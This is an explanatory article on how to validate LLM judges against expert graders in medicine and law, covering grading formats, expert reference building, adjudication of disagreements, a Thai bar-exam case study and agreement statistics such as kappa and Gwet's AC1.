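# How much validation an LLM judge needs before its scores are trusted in medicine, law and other expert fields

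## What an LLM judge does and what validating it means

A large language model (LLM) generates text in reply to a written instruction, called a prompt. An LLM judge is an LLM that grades the output of other models, using a fixed prompt and fixed settings. The judge receives the text to be graded along with the prompt, which sets out the task and the grading standard, and returns a score or verdict. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, trace the practice to a 2023 paper on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot test questions with human judgments for comparison. Validating a judge means checking whether its grades can replace those of the people who would otherwise do the grading.

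In medicine and law, experts' time is expensive, and grading takes a lot of it. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes a judge that scored a summary of a patient's records in 22 seconds, while physicians needed about ten minutes. It also covers a study in which clinicians spent 1,618 hours checking 13,290 statements from hospital notes. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 413 research questions with about nine grading criteria each. Grading all the answers requires about 50,000 separate decisions, which would take an attorney more than 800 hours at one minute per decision.

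### Three ways of asking for a grade

The simplest task for a judge is to score one answer. The 22-second judge scored each summary on a rubric of nine attributes, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) built a similar judge for German law exams. It receives the case, an expert's model solution and the candidate's solution, and marks the candidate on ten dimensions, such as spotting the issues and applying the law to the facts. The maximum total is 100 points, and 50 is a pass.

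A judge can also choose between two answers. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) gave five judges a general chat request and two responses, without naming the systems, and asked for a short justification followed by A, B or tie. Because judges can favour an answer because of its position, Han and Kim ran every comparison in both orders and recorded a tie if the two runs picked different systems. In a hospital, the two answers might be summaries of the same patient's stay. In law, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had both practising attorneys and LLM graders compare pairs of answers to 30 legal tasks.

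Pass-or-fail grading usually checks an answer against separate criteria. HealthBench, a 2025 set of health conversations, comes with physician-written criteria, which *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied to the AI-written overviews in Google Search. The judge received the user's question, the overview and one criterion at a time, and marked the criterion as met or not met. Each criterion carries points, which are negative if it describes an error. The score is the points earned divided by the most an answer could earn, as Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) explain in *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench.

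In a sample legal question from Legal Research Bench, a Virginia haulier leased two refrigerated trailers, the compressors failed, and the manufacturer went bankrupt. The task is to determine whether the haulier can stop paying the leasing company. The judge checks an answer against twelve criteria, and the answer counts as correct only if it meets all twelve and its citations are sound.

Whether graders choose between pairs of answers or score answers with a rubric can change the result. Yang and colleagues used answers that an LLM had produced at three intended levels of quality. The attorneys' choices between pairs recovered the intended order well (a mean rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect), but their rubric scores hardly recovered it (0.15). The LLM graders showed the same pattern. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of methods for grading legal answers, objects that the prompting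 had raised or lowered every aspect of quality together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they treat, and rubrics are good at catching those differences. Choosing between two answers also doesn't show whether either is good enough to use.

### Reliability and validity

A judge is reliable if it gives the same grade on a second run, or the same grade as other judges. It is valid if it grades the same qualities that experts grade. Reliability is easy to measure because it doesn't require experts, and Norman and colleagues note that many validations still report only repeatability.

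Their own tests of 21 judges show that a judge can be consistent but still biased and inaccurate. A judge that always picked the first answer, for example, would repeat itself perfectly. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had a test–retest score of 0.992, which is almost perfect. Yet the answer in one of the two positions won about 69 percent of its comparisons, compared with about 50 percent for an unbiased judge. On a benchmark with objectively correct labels, its kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.29.

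Agreement between LLM judges is weak evidence for the same reason. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had three LLM judges and three senior law students grade a model's reasoning in 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The LLM judges agreed with one another far more than the students did on how thoroughly the model had carried out each step (0.41 against 0.09 on a chance-corrected scale). But no LLM judge's scores had a correlation above 0.33 with the students' average.

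The study is weaker evidence against the judges than it seems. The students' scores bunched near the top of the scale and fell within one point of each other 87 percent of the time, so the 0.09 partly reflects that narrow range. If the 0.09 were accurate, the average of three students' scores would be so noisy that even a flawless judge could correlate with it at only about 0.5. The study shows that judges can share a pattern that the human graders lack, but it cannot show how far the judges are from experts.

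A judge that agrees well with experts may still be responding to something other than quality. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, set two conditions. A verdict should stay the same when rewording leaves the quality unchanged, and it should change when a small edit alters the quality, such as replacing the correct limitation period in a legal memo with a wrong one. Judges that scored 0.945 on the first condition scored 0.319 on the second. They also found that models given only surface form could reproduce 55 to 67 percent of the labels in five public datasets, so some of a judge's agreement may come from little more than length and layout.

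An average can also hide large differences in a judge's ability from one dimension to another. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and LLMs ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions.

### What the score is for

Nagl follows educational testing theory in treating a score as valid only for a particular use. The three uses that matter here are ranking systems, estimating how often a system's output is acceptable, and clearing single outputs for release. These uses tolerate quite different errors.

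Suppose systems A and B each write 1,000 discharge summaries. For both systems, an LLM judge fails 60 percent of the summaries in which experts would find a serious error and 5 percent of the sound ones.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with a serious error | 100 | 200 |
| Faulty summaries the judge fails | 60 | 120 |
| Sound summaries the judge fails | 45 | 40 |
| Summaries the judge passes | 895 | 840 |
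| Faulty summaries among those passed | 40 | 80 |

The judge agrees with the experts on about 90 percent of the summaries and correctly ranks A above B. Its estimate of quality is close for A (89.5 percent against a true 90) but too high for B (84 against 80). It is poor at screening individual summaries. If a hospital filed every summary the judge passed, almost one in ten of those from B would contain a serious error.

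The ranking survives because the judge's errors fall equally on both systems. Write θ for the share of outputs that experts would pass, *s* for the share of those that the judge also passes (its sensitivity), and *c* for the share of truly bad outputs that it fails (its specificity). The share *p* that the judge passes is then

*p* = θ*s* + (1 − θ)(1 − *c*).

If *s* and *c* are the same for both systems, the gap between their judged pass rates is the true gap multiplied by (*s* + *c* − 1). In the example that factor is 0.95 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.55, so a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 5.5, but the better system still scores higher. If the judge instead catches only 20 percent of B's faulty summaries, perhaps because B writes more fluently, it passes 920 of B's summaries and B scores higher than A.

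Both outcomes occur in practice. Han and Kim compared judges with the votes of ordinary chatbot users. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed only weakly with the votes on single comparisons (kappa 0.30), yet its ranking of nine systems differed from the human ranking on only two of the 36 pairs. GPT-6 Luna, given the same prompt, differed on 15. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reports that in search, LLM judges put every LLM-based ranking system above "oracle" systems that human assessors had placed higher. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the factor *s* + *c* − 1 separately for two models answering biology questions. For one judge, it was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. Applying one set of error rates to both models in that subject gave a confident result in the wrong direction.

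Estimating a pass rate is more demanding than ranking, because the size of the number matters as well as the order. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge agreed with human raters on 88.3 percent of GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes, yet it passed only 62.1 percent of the answers, while the humans passed 72.0 percent. The judge had rejected many correct but underspecified answers and accepted almost no wrong ones. The raters were two of the paper's authors, working from official answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) argues that correcting a judge's pass rate for such errors requires knowing the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

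This kind of strictness can do more harm when an answer has to meet every criterion. If a judge wrongly failed one met criterion in ten, independently each time, a fully correct answer with nine criteria would pass only 39 percent of the time. Drozdov and colleagues therefore chose the candidate judge with the most evenly balanced errors over the one with the highest kappa. Errors seem to have compounded little in their check, since the judge and attorneys agreed on about 87 percent of both single criteria and whole answers.

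When an LLM judge is used to clear individual outputs, the errors it misses matter most, because they reach the patient or client, while false alarms take up expert time for a second look. Nagl describes a Polish study in which an LLM judge had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, but still gave 85 to 90 points out of 100 to three model-written judgments that the examiners had failed with 8 to 37 points. High correlation with expert scores doesn't rule out such errors, because, as Nagl points out, a judge that graded every answer three points too high could still correlate perfectly with the experts. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a related problem, in which overall agreement can look strong because scores rise and fall with the prompt, even though the judge is bad at telling apart several answers to the same prompt.

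### What a validation covers

A validation covers a judge model, a prompt, a task and a population of outputs together, rather than the model alone, and there is evidence that changing any of the four can change the result.

An LLM judge's scores depend on its model and its prompt, including the rubric. Nagl cites work in which model updates shifted a judge's severity by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Genovese and colleagues report that adding worked examples to the prompt made GPT-4o a worse judge of clinical summaries. Hisada and colleagues compared a machine-translated rubric with one that physicians had adapted to Japanese practice. Verdicts changed on 17.7 percent of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3 percent when grading was repeated. The ranking of 18 models stayed much the same, so the machine translation would have been good enough for someone who only needed the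 ranking.

Norman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the labels record human preference, but the second-lowest on JudgeBench, where they record correctness.

The population of outputs is perhaps the easiest of the four to overlook. The BenGER judge's scores correlated with those of blind human graders at 0.76 on solutions written by people, some with AI help, and at 0.64 on solutions written by LLMs. There were only 15 LLM solutions, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, the correlation was lower on the kind of output the judge is mainly meant to grade, so validating it on student essays does not show that its grades on model output are reliable.

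### The order of the work

To validate an LLM judge, experts first label a sample of outputs, and a rule or a further reviewer settles their disagreements. The evaluator then picks a statistic for comparing the judge with the experts, sets the level required for the intended use, and works out how many items the experts must label to show that the judge reaches it. Next, the evaluator checks whether a perfect or near-perfect result comes from too small a sample to be trusted, and whether the judge favours models related to it. The last steps are to correct the scores for the judge's known errors and to repeat the comparison when something changes. The published medical and legal studies discussed later completed some of these steps and skipped others.

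## Building the expert reference and settling disagreements

An expert reference is the label that a validation treats as correct for each item, where an item is one thing to grade, such as an answer or one criterion applied to an answer. Experts make mistakes and disagree, so some of these labels are wrong, and a judge that grades those items correctly is marked wrong. The choice of experts and of the rule for settling their disagreements can change a judge's validation score as much as replacing the judge with another model.

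### Choosing the experts

A professional qualification is weak evidence that someone's ratings are accurate. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 patient descriptions into three risk classes. Their agreement with an adjudicated standard ranged from 0.15 to 0.93 on weighted kappa, a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. An evaluator who hired only one of the eight would have had no way to tell whether the resulting reference was nearly perfect or nearly useless.

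The experts should resemble the people whose judgment the LLM judge will stand in for, and seniority may matter. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a study of answers to eye-care questions, a senior ophthalmologist rated the answers lower than a resident did on accuracy, completeness and empathy. On accuracy, the LLM judge agreed about equally well with both doctors (kappa 0.79 and 0.75).

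Raters who helped build the test are a weaker choice. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four LLM judges with an author and two outside clinicians. One of the clinicians agreed so closely with the author that a majority vote mostly reproduced the author's labels, so the paper used each outside clinician as a separate reference. The judges looked clearly too lenient next to the stricter clinician, but less so next to the other.

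Many studies use very few experts or none. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 49 healthcare studies with LLM judges. Thirteen had no expert validation, and the rest used a median of three experts. For comparison, an older study of AI for reading retinal photographs used the majority decision of at least seven ophthalmologists as its reference.

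### Independent and blind ratings

Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that several clinicians apply the same rubric to the same cases. On the first pass, the clinicians should not see one another's ratings or the judge's score. People who see a machine's judgment tend to shift their own towards it. In a mammography experiment that the paper cites, incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

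In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a clinician reviewed ten facts that an automated audit had rated as critical and missing from clinical notes. The clinician rated only one as critical when working blind, but accepted six after reading the audit's reasoning. Some of that change corrected the quick first pass, which had overlooked context from the consultation. But correction is hard to separate from persuasion once an expert has seen the audit's reasoning. The paper reports both results, with the blind one first, which seems the right practice.

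Some evaluators ask experts to look again only at the items where they disagreed with the judge. On a yes-or-no criterion, any label the experts change will then match the judge's, so the judge's score can only rise. Mistakes that the judge and the experts share stay in the reference. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing a random sample of the agreements as well.

Experts also should not know which system wrote the text, since their opinion of a model could bias their grades. This matters most when the evaluator later tests whether the judge favours models related to it. For *NPCBench* (2026), a benchmark on a cancer of the nose and throat, physicians labelled 1,017 criteria on answers from nine models, 859 of them without seeing the model's name.

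### The pilot and main rounds

In a pilot round, the experts rate a few items and compare notes, which exposes vague criteria and unhelpful scales. *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of how to grade long answers to clinical questions, found that the options "partially agree" and "partially disagree" added variability but no useful information, so it merged them with "agree" and "disagree" respectively. The evaluator should keep pilot items out of the main round, because the experts have already discussed them.

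In the main round, the rubric stays fixed and every expert rates every item alone. For *LEXam* (2025), a collection of law exam questions, three legal experts received brief calibration instructions and then scored 50 answers from 0 to 10, blind and independently. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.70. Asking experts for a short reason with each rating helps, because the reason can show whether a disagreement comes from an oversight or from a different reading of the rubric.

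### Rules for settling disagreements

Adjudication turns conflicting ratings into one label. The evaluator should choose the adjudication rule before seeing the ratings, since it would otherwise be easy to pick whichever rule makes the LLM judge look most accurate. To compare the rules, suppose that each expert is right 90 percent of the time on a yes-or-no criterion and that the experts' errors are independent.

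If a single expert is right 90 percent of the time, a flawless judge will agree with that expert only 90 percent of the time, and the expert's mistakes will look like the judge's. With only one set of ratings, the evaluator can't see how often experts disagree and so can't estimate the size of this effect. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared LLM judges with one legal expert in assessing explanations of human rights rulings, using 30 documents. Kappa was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, with wide uncertainty. The expert's own ratings were stable, but that doesn't show that other lawyers would have given the same ones.

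**A majority of three.** The majority is right if all three experts are right, or if exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972.

A flawless judge now scores 97.2 percent, and would score 99.1 percent with five experts. The final label doesn't show whether the experts voted 3–0 or 2–1. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) used this majority rule on 400 cases. Its three experts had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.63, so a fair number of the labels must have come from split votes.

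**A third expert can break ties.** Two experts rate every item, and a third rates only those on which they disagree. For yes-or-no labels, this gives the same 97.2 percent, but the third expert rates only 18 percent of the items. If the same person breaks every tie, however, that person alone decides the reference label for all the difficult items. A tie-breaker who sees the first two ratings is also no longer independent.

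**Dropping the disputed items.** Two clinicians rated suggestions from *POET*, a system that suggests eligibility criteria for clinical trials. *POET* (2026) kept the 145 of 200 ratings on which they agreed, and the LLM judge matched 77 percent of those. Dropping the rest leaves cleaner labels but an easier sample. The result doesn't measure how the judge performs on the 55 disputed cases, where it is probably most likely to go wrong too.

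Discussing disagreements until the experts reach consensus can fix oversights that a vote would leave in place. It can also let the most senior or most confident person win, and the agreed label does not show which of these happened. Another panel might well have agreed on a different label. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a second panel re-scored 30 cases, and its scores matched the first panel's less closely than the scores from a group of LLM judges did. Abou Mrad and colleagues advise keeping the original ratings however the evaluator settles disagreements.

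The evaluator can also keep every expert's rating, without adjudication, and compare the judge with each expert in turn. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) did this with three experts and reported an average agreement of 80.1 percent. This method preserves real differences of opinion, but it also counts plain mistakes as opinions, so a flawless judge would again reach only 90 percent agreement. The average can also hide that a judge agrees closely with one expert and contradicts another.

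### When experts make the same mistakes

The gain from a majority vote depends on the experts' errors being independent. That assumption is optimistic for people who trained on the same textbooks and apply the same ambiguous rubric. Each expert is still right 90 percent of the time in every row of the table below.

| How the experts' errors arise | Two experts agree | Majority of three is right |
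|---|---|---|
| Independently | 82% | 97.2% |
| 5% of items mislead every expert, and the other errors are independent | 90.5% | 94.2% |
| 20% of items are a coin toss for every expert, and the rest are easy | 90% | 90% |
| All experts err on the same items | 100% | 90% |

The experts in the lower three rows agree with each other more than those in the first row, but their majority is right less often. High agreement alone therefore doesn't show that the reference is good. Extra experts don't help much either. In the second row, the majority's accuracy could not rise above 95 percent however many experts were added.

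A judge may be misled by the same items as the experts, since LLMs learn from much of the same literature. In the second row, a judge that was wrong on exactly those 5 percent of items would agree with the majority 99.2 percent of the time, while a flawless judge would agree 94.2 percent of the time, so the evaluator would pick the worse judge. To detect this, the evaluator needs some evidence that doesn't depend on expert opinion. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, for example, measured how well judges detected omissions in notes from which the researchers had deliberately removed facts, so the researchers knew what was missing.

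### The Thai bar-exam study

In the cases so far, each item had one right label, which experts sometimes missed. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) covers a case where the rubric allows two right labels. The researchers held a mock Thai bar exam with three essay questions on partnership and company law. Forty-two people preparing for the bar and eight LLMs took it, and the LLMs' answers went into the same booklets as the people's. The examiners did not know that any candidate was an LLM.

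Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council wrote the questions and model answers. They then each graded the same 15 answers, from five candidates, without seeing each other's scores. Next, 26 LLM judges graded those 15 answers using the same materials as the examiners, which were the question, the official grading regulation, the model answer and the candidate's answer.

The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of raters. The examiners reached 0.36, and a core panel of three large models reached 0.77. On the ten answers to the first and third questions, however, both panels reached 0.75. The paper calls agreement on these ten answers "universal" across all 29 raters, but that word is too strong for an alpha of 0.75, and the examiners gave one of them 3, 4 and 6 points out of 10.

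The difference came from the five answers to the second question, where the examiners' alpha fell to −0.34, meaning agreement worse than chance, while the core panel's was 0.68. The abstract counts all five answers as contested, but the scores show a split on only three. In each of these, the candidate reached the correct conclusion but did not cite the section of the code that decides the case, an exception for people who deal with a company in good faith. Under the regulation, a correct conclusion earns 0 to 1 points if the reasoning is unusable and 7 to 8 if it is good, but the regulation doesn't specify which range applies when the decisive citation is missing. Examiner A treated the omission as fatal, while B and C treated it as a minor gap.

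| Disputed answer | A | B | C | Average of examiners | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro | GPT-5.4 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5.0 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

Of the 26 judges, 22 averaged at least 5 points on these answers, which the paper classes as agreeing with B and C. These 22 included large and small models from many developers. Three more averaged between 4.5 and 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near A's reading, but not consistently, since it gave the first answer 5.5.

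Some of the judges only partly sided with B and C. The three large models identified the missing section every time, but they gave the first answer 5.5 to 6 points, a middle grade that none of the examiners chose. The evidence is also thin. It covers three answers to one question, and only one examiner was in the minority, so it can't show how many Thai examiners would grade as A did. The study does show that 26 judges can favor the same side on a point where qualified people differ, so adding more LLM judges to a panel may not bring back the missing view.

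The researchers deliberately left out a pilot round, arguing that it would erase the variation they wanted to measure. They also argued that this variation is present but hidden in benchmarks that rely on a single expert. Leaving out the pilot was reasonable for their purpose, but an evaluator building a reference wants to reduce the variation. A short discussion might have exposed the gap in the regulation before anyone graded the main set.

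### Whether a majority vote erases a legitimate position

On the disputed answers, a majority vote makes 6 to 8 points the correct grade and turns A's grades into errors, although A had not misread anything. All three examiners saw the same omission and accepted the same conclusion, and the regulation permits both gradings. Akarajaradwong and colleagues add that this loss also affects the choice of judge. An evaluator who picks the judge that agrees best with the panel will reject any judge that grades as A does.

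Averaging the examiners' scores doesn't solve the problem. The average for the first answer is 5.3, a grade that no examiner defended. It happens to be close to the grades the three large models gave, so the models would look very accurate if they were compared with the average.

Defenders of the majority vote can reply that grading needs one standard, because a candidate can't both pass and fail, and that a vote is a fair way to choose when the rubric doesn't settle the question. They can add that a lone dissenter may just be strict. A's average on the other 12 answers was 5.5, compared with 6.3 for B and 6.1 for C.

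This is a good reason to decide a candidate's grade by vote, but a weaker one for reporting that a judge "agrees with experts" when it agrees with two out of three. An evaluator who keeps the original ratings can use the majority label and still report which reading the judge's scores match.

Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest deciding how to handle disagreement criterion by criterion. Whether a clinical note kept the instruction to seek emergency care is a matter of fact, so if raters disagree, someone made a mistake that adjudication should correct. But clinicians can reasonably differ on whether a note is complete enough, so the evaluator should keep the spread of ratings and report where the judge falls within it. The Bar Council could also settle the Thai dispute by writing into the regulation how much to deduct for a missing citation. The evaluator could then give the judge the same rule.

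Sometimes the lone dissenter is right. Suppose each expert independently has a 60 percent chance of noticing a particular dosing error. A majority of three experts will notice it only 65 percent of the time, but at least one will notice it 94 percent of the time. When the task is to find serious errors, a flag from a single expert is worth reviewing before the majority overrules it.

### How the choice of reference moves the result

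The largest shift in agreement comes from *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025), which describes a system that summarises medical records and checks its own output. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, the system's judge agreed with at least one expert 83 percent of the time but with the majority of experts only 51 percent of the time. If both figures cover the same items, the judge gave about a third of them a label that some expert supported but most did not.

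Agreement with at least one expert is easy to achieve on a yes-or-no criterion, because any verdict matches somebody when the experts split. With three experts who are each right 90 percent of the time, a judge that tossed a coin would agree with at least one of them 63.5 percent of the time. The 83 percent figure may support the claim that some expert would usually defend the judge's labels, but not that the judge grades as most experts would.

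*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison because only the experts differed. It contains 2,500 Chinese medical cases with 30 yes-or-no criteria each. Two groups of physicians separately labelled the same 82,500 criteria, applied to answers from 11 models. The first group had 90 physicians, 80 of them residents. The second had 45, nearly all attending physicians and none residents. The scores are macro-F1, which weights accuracy on met and unmet criteria equally and reaches 1 for perfect agreement.

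| Judge | Against the mostly resident group | Against the senior group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3-8B, further trained on physicians' labels | 0.844 | 0.808 |

All three judges did worse against the senior group than against the first group. GPT-5.1 and the untrained Qwen model are practically tied when the first group is the reference, but Qwen is clearly ahead when the senior group is. The two groups' agreement with each other averaged 0.772 across the 11 models, so GPT-5.1 is either slightly above or clearly below the human level, depending on which physicians supply the labels.

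This doesn't show that the senior physicians were more accurate. Part of the gap arose because GPT-5.1 was stricter than both groups. It marked 37 percent of the criteria as met, compared with 51 percent for the first group and 54 percent for the second, so it was bound to disagree more with the second.

Like the Thai law examiners, the physicians in *ClinConsensus* disagreed over whether an answer should get credit for a point it only implies. In one case, a patient with diabetes had chest tightness and had nearly fainted. One model's answer gave broadly correct advice but left some specifics implicit, such as when to call for emergency help. The physicians differed on whether general advice satisfied a specific criterion, and the two groups' agreement on that answer was only 0.25, compared with 0.92 on another model's answer to the same case. A rubric can settle this question in advance,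 and a pilot round is an easy way to discover that it needs settling.

When a criterion is clear, it hardly matters which expert serves as the reference. For *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians read 95 simulated emergency-care conversations and decided whether the model had given in to the patient's pressure. Their kappa with each other was 0.94, and a panel of three LLM judges had a kappa of 0.96 with one physician and 0.94 with the other. The physicians differed on a rarer outcome, in which the model avoided the issue. One found it in 5 conversations and the other in 10, while the judge panel found it in none.

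## Which agreement statistic to report

When every item has a reference label, the evaluator can count how often the judge matches the experts, but this count is a poor measure of the judge if most items have the same label. Suppose experts check 100 criteria and mark 90 as met and 10 as not met. Judge X marks 86 of the 90 as met and 4 of the 10 as not met. Judge Y marks every criterion as met, whatever the answer contains. Both judges agree with the experts on 90 criteria, although Y would never report a fault.

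| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 96% | 100% |
| Specificity | 40% | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.39 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.39 | −0.05 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

### Statistics for yes-or-no labels

**Percent agreement** is the number of matching labels divided by the number of items. It works for any kind of label and needs no explanation. Because it gives every item the same weight, the 90 met criteria together outweigh the 10 unmet ones, and the two judges look equally good.

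**Sensitivity and specificity** measure agreement separately for the answers experts passed and the answers they faulted, which shows which way a judge errs. X's sensitivity is 86/90, or 96 percent, and its specificity is 4/10, or 40 percent, so X passes most of the faulty answers. Neither figure changes merely because faults become rarer or more common, so an evaluator can estimate both on a sample with extra faulty answers, as long as the added faults are as hard to spot as the usual ones.

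Sensitivity and specificity don't show how far to trust a single "not met" verdict. X gives eight such verdicts, and four are right. If only one criterion in 100 were unmet, only one in twelve "not met" verdicts would be right at the same sensitivity and specificity. The specificity estimate is also based on only ten criteria, so the number of items per label matters when choosing the sample size.

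**Cohen's kappa** compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two unrelated raters would reach if each kept its own label frequencies. Write *a* for the observed agreement and *e* for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

The experts mark 90 percent of the criteria as met and X marks 92 percent. If the two sets of labels were unrelated, they would agree on "met" in 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.828 of cases and on "not met" in 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.008, so *e* is 0.836. Kappa is then (0.900 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) = 0.39. For Y, *e* is 0.90, the same as its actual agreement, so kappa is 0.

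Kappa suits two raters and unordered labels. It treats the raters symmetrically, so it can't show whether the judge is too strict or too lenient. A kappa well below the raw agreement doesn't prove that the labels are skewed, because 80 percent agreement gives a kappa of about 0.60 even when yes-or-no labels are evenly split. In their review of healthcare studies, Li and colleagues cite one with 80 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.59 as a sign that a single category dominated. If the labels were yes or no, those figures imply chance agreement of about 51 percent, which means the labels were close to evenly split.

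**Krippendorff's alpha** starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha calculates the expected disagreement by pooling all raters' labels and drawing pairs at random. For X, alpha is 1 − 0.100/0.165 = 0.39. Its advantage is that it can handle any number of raters, missing ratings, and ordered or numerical labels, given a suitable measure of distance between the labels.

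Arize's *How to measure human-LLM judge alignment*, a guide from a company that sells evaluation software, warns against reporting a single alpha for the experts and the judge together. With three experts and one judge, three of the six pairs of raters are two experts, so good agreement among the experts can hide a bad judge.

**Macro-F1** is the average of the F1 scores for each label. A label's F1 is twice the number of items to which both the judge and the experts gave it, divided by the number of times the judge used it plus the number of times the experts did. For X, "met" scores 2 × 86 / (92 + 90) = 0.95 and "not met" scores 2 × 4 / (8 + 10) = 0.44, which average 0.69. Macro-F1 suits two or more unordered labels and gives rare labels the same weight as common ones. Like kappa, it doesn't show the direction of the errors. It also has no fixed value for a useless judge. Y scores 0.47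 here but would score 0.33 if the labels were evenly split, so a macro-F1 means little without the label counts.

### Kappa under skewed labels and the case for AC1

Many statisticians dislike that kappa can be very low even when two raters almost always agree. For example, if a judge is right on 90 percent of the met criteria and 90 percent of the unmet ones, its kappa is 0.80 when half the criteria are met but about 0.43 when 95 percent are met.

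| Criteria that are met | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | "Not met" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 0.59 | 0.87 | 50% |
| 95% | 90% | 0.43 | 0.88 | 32% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.14 | 0.89 | 8% |

The judge's kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.14 as one label becomes much more common, even though the judge hasn't changed. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends a different statistic once one label covers more than 60 percent of items. That threshold seems low, since this judge's kappa would still be 0.79 at 60 percent, but the drop is large when the labels are more heavily skewed.

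Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed AC1 as a more stable coefficient. The idea behind it is that raters are certain about some items and toss a coin on the rest, so that only the coin tosses produce agreement by chance. Half of those agree. Gwet estimates the share of coin-toss items as 4π(1 − π), where π is the share of "met" labels averaged over the two raters. Chance agreement is therefore γ = 2π(1 − π), and

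AC1 = (*a* − γ) / (1 − γ).

For X, π is 0.91, γ is 0.164 and AC1 is 0.88.

Kappa can be low in small clinical samples even when raters agree on almost every patient. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), pairs of raters, mostly psychiatrists, diagnosed personality disorders. One pair agreed that seven of eight patients did not have avoidant personality disorder and disagreed about the eighth. Their kappa was 0, which means agreement no better than chance, while their AC1 was 0.86. Another pair agreed on 17 of 19 patients about antisocial personality disorder, with a kappa of 0.44 and an AC1 of 0.87. The paper, which Gwet co-authored, concludes that AC1 is superior.

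Kappa can also change a lot with a single judgment when one label is rare. If Judge X had labelled one more of the ten unmet criteria correctly, its kappa would have risen from 0.39 to 0.48, while its AC1 would have risen only from 0.88 to 0.89.

The case against AC1 is that it gives the most credit for agreement when agreement is easiest. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, point out that γ is the probability that two unrelated raters with the same label frequencies would disagree. This probability falls as one label becomes more common, which raises AC1. In their example, two raters each mark 90 percent of items as positive and disagree on as many items as those totals allow, which still leaves them agreeing on 80 percent. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76.

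The choice depends on whether the rare label matters. For an evaluator who wants to know how often two raters would give the same label, AC1 is stable and easy to defend. But in medicine and law, the rare label is usually the fault the judge is meant to find, and Judge Y, which finds no faults, has a slightly higher AC1 than Judge X. The last column of the table suggests that kappa's fall is partly real, because the judge's "not met" verdicts become less trustworthy as faults become rarer. In the sample of eight patients, the raters never agreed that anyone had the disorder, so there is no evidence that they can recognise it. Both statistics misrepresent this, the AC1 of 0.86 more than the kappa of 0.

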